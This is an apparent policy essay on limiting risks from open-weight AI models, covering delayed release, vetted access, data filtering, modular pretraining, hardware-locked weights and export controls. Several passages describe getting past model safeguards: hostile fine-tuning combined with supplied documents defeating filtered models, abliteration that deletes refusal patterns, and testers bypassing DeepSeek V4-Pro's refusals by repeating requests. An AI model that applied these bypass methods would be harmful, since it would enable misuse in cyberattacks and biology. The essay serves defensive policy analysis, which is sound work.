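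Required testing has opponents too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, fear safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Anthropic, which wants mandatory tests, would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. It also accepts that testing would work only if it were global and the Chinese government agreed to it. Beijing might agree. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that in July Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability" in the same speech. Webster thinks Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

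### Waiting for defenders

AISI treats the months between a strong closed model and the first open model to match it as preparation time for defenders. A lab can create such a period on purpose by withholding the weights at first. During that time, it can use the model to look for flaws in widely used software, or let the maintainers do so, and report what it finds. It then publishes the weights once the fixes have reached most users.

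Delaying a release works best when the risk comes from known software flaws that somebody can repair in the meantime. It does less about the model's skill at finding flaws, since the model will also find them in programs people write after its release. Delay does little for a hospital that never installs updates, and a delay of a few months would hardly help vaccine developers.

The length of the delay should therefore depend on what has to happen during it. Two weeks, the time Z.ai took with GLM-5.3, is enough to warn maintainers but probably not enough for most users to install their fixes. The lab also needs to watch its competitors, because once someone else publishes an equally capable model, further waiting protects nobody. During the delay, the lab can host the model and charge for access if it can afford the servers, though a volunteer collective often can't.

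### Vetted people and institutions

Structured access means letting chosen users work with a model without giving them its weights. The lab or a partner runs the model, approves each applicant, records what users do and can end their access. A researcher studying the model's internals can send experiments for the lab to run. This is slower than working on a private copy, and the lab sees the research before anyone else does.

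Özcan and colleagues suggest that labs might in future release some weights only to verified users for approved purposes, as some medical databases do with their data. Researchers would have more freedom than with hosted access, but any of them could leak the weights, and the EAR would apply because the lab hadn't published them.

Vetting can consider country without making it the deciding factor. A university in Beijing may be honest, but Chinese law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, so officials could order it to hand over the weights. A lab could reasonably offer the university hosted access instead of a copy. But the same law is a poor reason to turn away a Chinese doctoral student in Toronto, who could work on a Canadian university's secured server like the rest of the research group.

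R Street Institute's *Model Panic* counts tiered access among the policies that make American models harder to get or less reliable, and predicts that such policies will discourage users. That objection is strong for a general-purpose model with good Chinese substitutes, but much weaker for a model that stands out mainly because it is good at something dangerous.

### Weights without the dangerous extras

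A lab can publish a model's weights but withhold other things that dangerous uses often need, such as a harness or specialised training texts. A harness is a program that lets a model run commands, read the results and keep going for hours, which makes it better at attacking networks. Training on specialised texts makes a model that knows a little virology more useful to an attacker.

Researchers already require registration for some data. WMDP-Bio is a public set of questions that anyone can use to test a model's knowledge of hazardous biology. Only people who register can get the 24,453 documents on the subject that were assembled alongside it, which could be used to train a model.

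Withholding part of a system protects against misuse only as long as that part is hard to replace. Rare data, such as the harbour records in the earlier ship-spotting example, may take years to collect. But a harness is just software, and a model that writes good code can help write its own. For hacking, withholding the tools probably delays a competent group by days or weeks at most, though it may stop a beginner for longer.

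### Removing the knowledge itself

Labs could keep dangerous material out of a model's training data, so that removing the model's refusals wouldn't expose that knowledge. The best evidence that this can work comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford researchers. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same kind of text, some with material related to biological weapons and some without it.

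Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms typical of hazardous biology, which takes little computation. Documents with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training data, then went to a small language model that classified their content. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word search had flagged.

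O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this training. The usual safeguards, which developers add after the main training, tend to fail within several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

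That is a large improvement, but the researchers also found two ways around it. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, which retrains the model so that hazardous subjects scramble its internal activity, helps against this. But combining the two attacks, by first fine-tuning a model and then supplying it with documents, defeated every defence they tested.

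The same result may not hold everywhere. The models were small, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one answered half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. The questions test harmless facts as a proxy for dangerous ones. Biology may also be easier to filter than software security, because much of the danger lies in specialised knowledge. Finding software flaws is closer to a skill, and filtering it out might remove much of what programmers want from a model.

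Filtering also takes knowledge away from honest users, as it did with Evo 2. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM that is meant to avoid this. According to Anthropic, whose researchers took part, GRAM adds extra neurons (the small computing units of a network) to every layer of the model and groups them into modules, one for each dangerous subject. When the training text is about virology, the training program freezes the general weights and updates only the virology module. The developer can later delete that module.

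One training run can thus produce several models. A lab could publish the version without the virology module and give the complete one to a vetted laboratory. In experiments, Roland and colleagues found that the stripped models came close to models trained separately on filtered data. They began with a tiny model trained on children's stories. AE Studio, the company that led the work, says they have since gone up to 5 billion parameters. Nobody has yet used GRAM in a commercial model, and the complete version can still leak like any other file.

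Most current releases have nothing as durable as this. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model sometimes refused, mostly when asked to reverse-engineer a program. The testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

### Weights tied to approved hardware

A lab could in principle restrict access by machine instead of by person, publishing its weights in encrypted form and giving the key only to approved chips. Before receiving the key, a chip would have to prove its identity and show that it was running an approved program. The weights would then be readable only inside the chip, so the chip's owner could use the model without being able to copy it.

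If this worked, it would stop the onward copying that defeats geofences and licences. But the recipient owns the machine and can attack it for as long as they like, and one successful attack produces an ordinary file that runs anywhere. An approved chip in Singapore can also serve a user in Beijing over the internet. No major open lab seems to distribute its models this way.

The larger objection is that such a model would hardly be open. Its users couldn't inspect or fine-tune the weights unless the approved program allowed it, and people with ordinary laptops couldn't use it at all. It would be more like a hosted service that runs in the customer's own building, which might suit a hospital that wants to keep its records private.

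The security conditions in BIS's abandoned rule on closed models were the closest legal equivalent. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, they governed how companies stored weights abroad but did nothing to make a stolen file unusable elsewhere.

### Release to allied countries only

A lab might compromise by giving the weights to anyone in friendly countries and nobody else. This would rely on governments' existing decisions about whom to trust, without vetting the people who receive the weights. A friendly government doesn't reduce the number of people who hold the file or make them guard it more carefully, and the chance of a leak depends on both.

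BIS's abandoned rule named 18 countries as close partners. If a lab gave its weights to one national institute in each, and each institute had a 0.5% chance of leaking them, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak would be about 9%. With a thousand recipients in each country, a leak would be practically certain. Releasing weights to allies therefore resembles releasing them to a small vetted group only while the number of recipients stays small, and then the vetting protects the weights, rather than the choice of countries.

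Groups of approved users tend to grow. Meta's list of governments that may use Llama for defence grew within a year. Each addition was reasonable, but each would have made a leak more likely if the weights had been secret.

An allied list would also do political harm. R Street Institute argues that the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models helped Chinese developers and showed the world that the American government had a "kill switch". An article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can capture most of AI's economic benefits by keeping its best models from rivals. An allied list would also leave out India, Brazil and most of Africa, where defenders need to fix their software too. The strongest case for such a list is that it could give a brief head start to a few national cybersecurity agencies, which know how to keep secrets and have a duty to warn everybody else.

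### Controls on things other than weights

Governments may be able to restrict something other than the published file. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but he argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work, though "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is something a rival needs and can't easily get elsewhere. Officials, companies and other writers have proposed several, and each has to keep a dangerous ability from someone who can already download the best open models.

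**Chips.** Anthropic argues that without American chips China can't build stronger models than the United States. If so, withholding chips delays Chinese labs in publishing an equal model, which gives more time to a lab that withholds its own model. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) replies that much progress now comes from more efficient methods, and that the controls limited DeepSeek's computing power but it still produced highly competitive models. GLM-5.3 supports that reply, since Z.ai improved it without training a new base model. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues that the controls delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. That seems right, and a delay is worth having. But chip controls do much less to stop an institute from running a model it has already downloaded, because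 running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

**Distillation.** CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that the money companies have spent guarding their weights doesn't prevent distillation, because a rival doesn't need the weights. Once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains, others can distil from its model. A company therefore has to prevent the first extraction, which the record of fake accounts suggests is difficult. Governments can punish the companies responsible, and in July Uren thought Washington seemed certain to put some on the Entity List. These measures protect closed labs, but open labs can't use them, because anyone who has downloaded an open model can query it as much as they like without an account.

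**Hosting sites and cloud companies.** MacCarthy would ban any model that fails a safety assessment, whatever country it comes from, and enforce the ban through cloud companies and hosting sites such as Hugging Face. American law reaches many of the places where people would get or run such a model. The ban could keep a dangerous model away from casual users, and might have stopped the LAMEHUG malware, which depended on a model hosted by Hugging Face. But LLaMA spread by torrent, and the institute in Beijing has its own machines. MacCarthy recognises that facilities outside American jurisdiction are the real difficulty, and hopes for cooperation with China on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

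Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* focuses on what a model produces rather than on its weights. If a model explains how to make a controlled item, the explanation itself may be controlled information. A company that hosts a model can screen its answers for this information, but no one can do so when the model runs on someone's own computer. For open weights, the idea therefore only gives labs another reason to test and filter before they publish.

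Chip controls come closest to passing the test because they affect how soon a substitute appears. An open lab can't apply any of these controls to its own release, and none of them can recall a file that people already have.

### Three releases

A lab's choice should depend on what it is about to publish. Just Security has also published an argument for deciding model by model. Export controls on open models would force developers to check users' identities, which would destroy open access, and would do little to prevent domestic misuse.

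The first case is a university group with a code library for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The library lets researchers read and alter a model's internal activity. It contains no weights, so there is little to test. It carries some risk, because people make abliterated models by finding the internal pattern behind refusals and deleting it, and a good library makes that easier. But the method is public, and ordinary fine-tuning also removes refusals. The group should publish the library, perhaps without a ready-made script for removing refusals. Roland and colleagues have released the code for GRAM to everyone, including people who might look for ways to defeat it.

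A country condition would add work here without any benefit. The group would have to check users and might lose the EAR's exclusion for published software. The condition would also turn away people who report errors, and a safety tool gets better when more people try to break it.

Next, suppose a company has trained a general model with 30 billion parameters that is about as good as the open models of its size. There are many of these, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese, among the capable ones. The company should fine-tune a copy for harmful tasks and compare it with those models, in case it is unusually good at one task. Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data costs little and is worth doing, even though an attacker can choose a different model. If someone later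 finds a way to make every lab filter, this company will already be doing it.

If the test finds nothing unusual, the company can publish. Barring the institute in Beijing would gain no time, since an equal model is already on Hugging Face. A company that objects to military use can say so publicly without listing countries in the licence.

The hard case is a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than any open model. The lab should withhold its weights. Filtering is unlikely to remove the skill without ruining the model for programmers, and if the lab released the weights without the harness, a competent attacker could soon build a replacement. The lab can host the model, or ask a partner to do so, and invite people who maintain important software to use it. It can then test the best open models every month. Once one of them is as good, withholding the weights no longer protects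 much, and the lab can publish them if people have installed fixes for the worst flaws. If none is as good, the lab should keep withholding the weights and offering access.

During the hosted period, a lab should consider an applicant's country when deciding how much access to give, because the applicant's government may be able to demand details of any flaws the applicant finds. But the same question applies to the lab's own government, and the answer may differ between two applicants in the same city. A maintainer in Shanghai could receive reports on flaws in their own code without ever using the model. The lab would give neither reports nor access to an employee of the military institute or to a contractor in Virginia who wanted the model for attacks.
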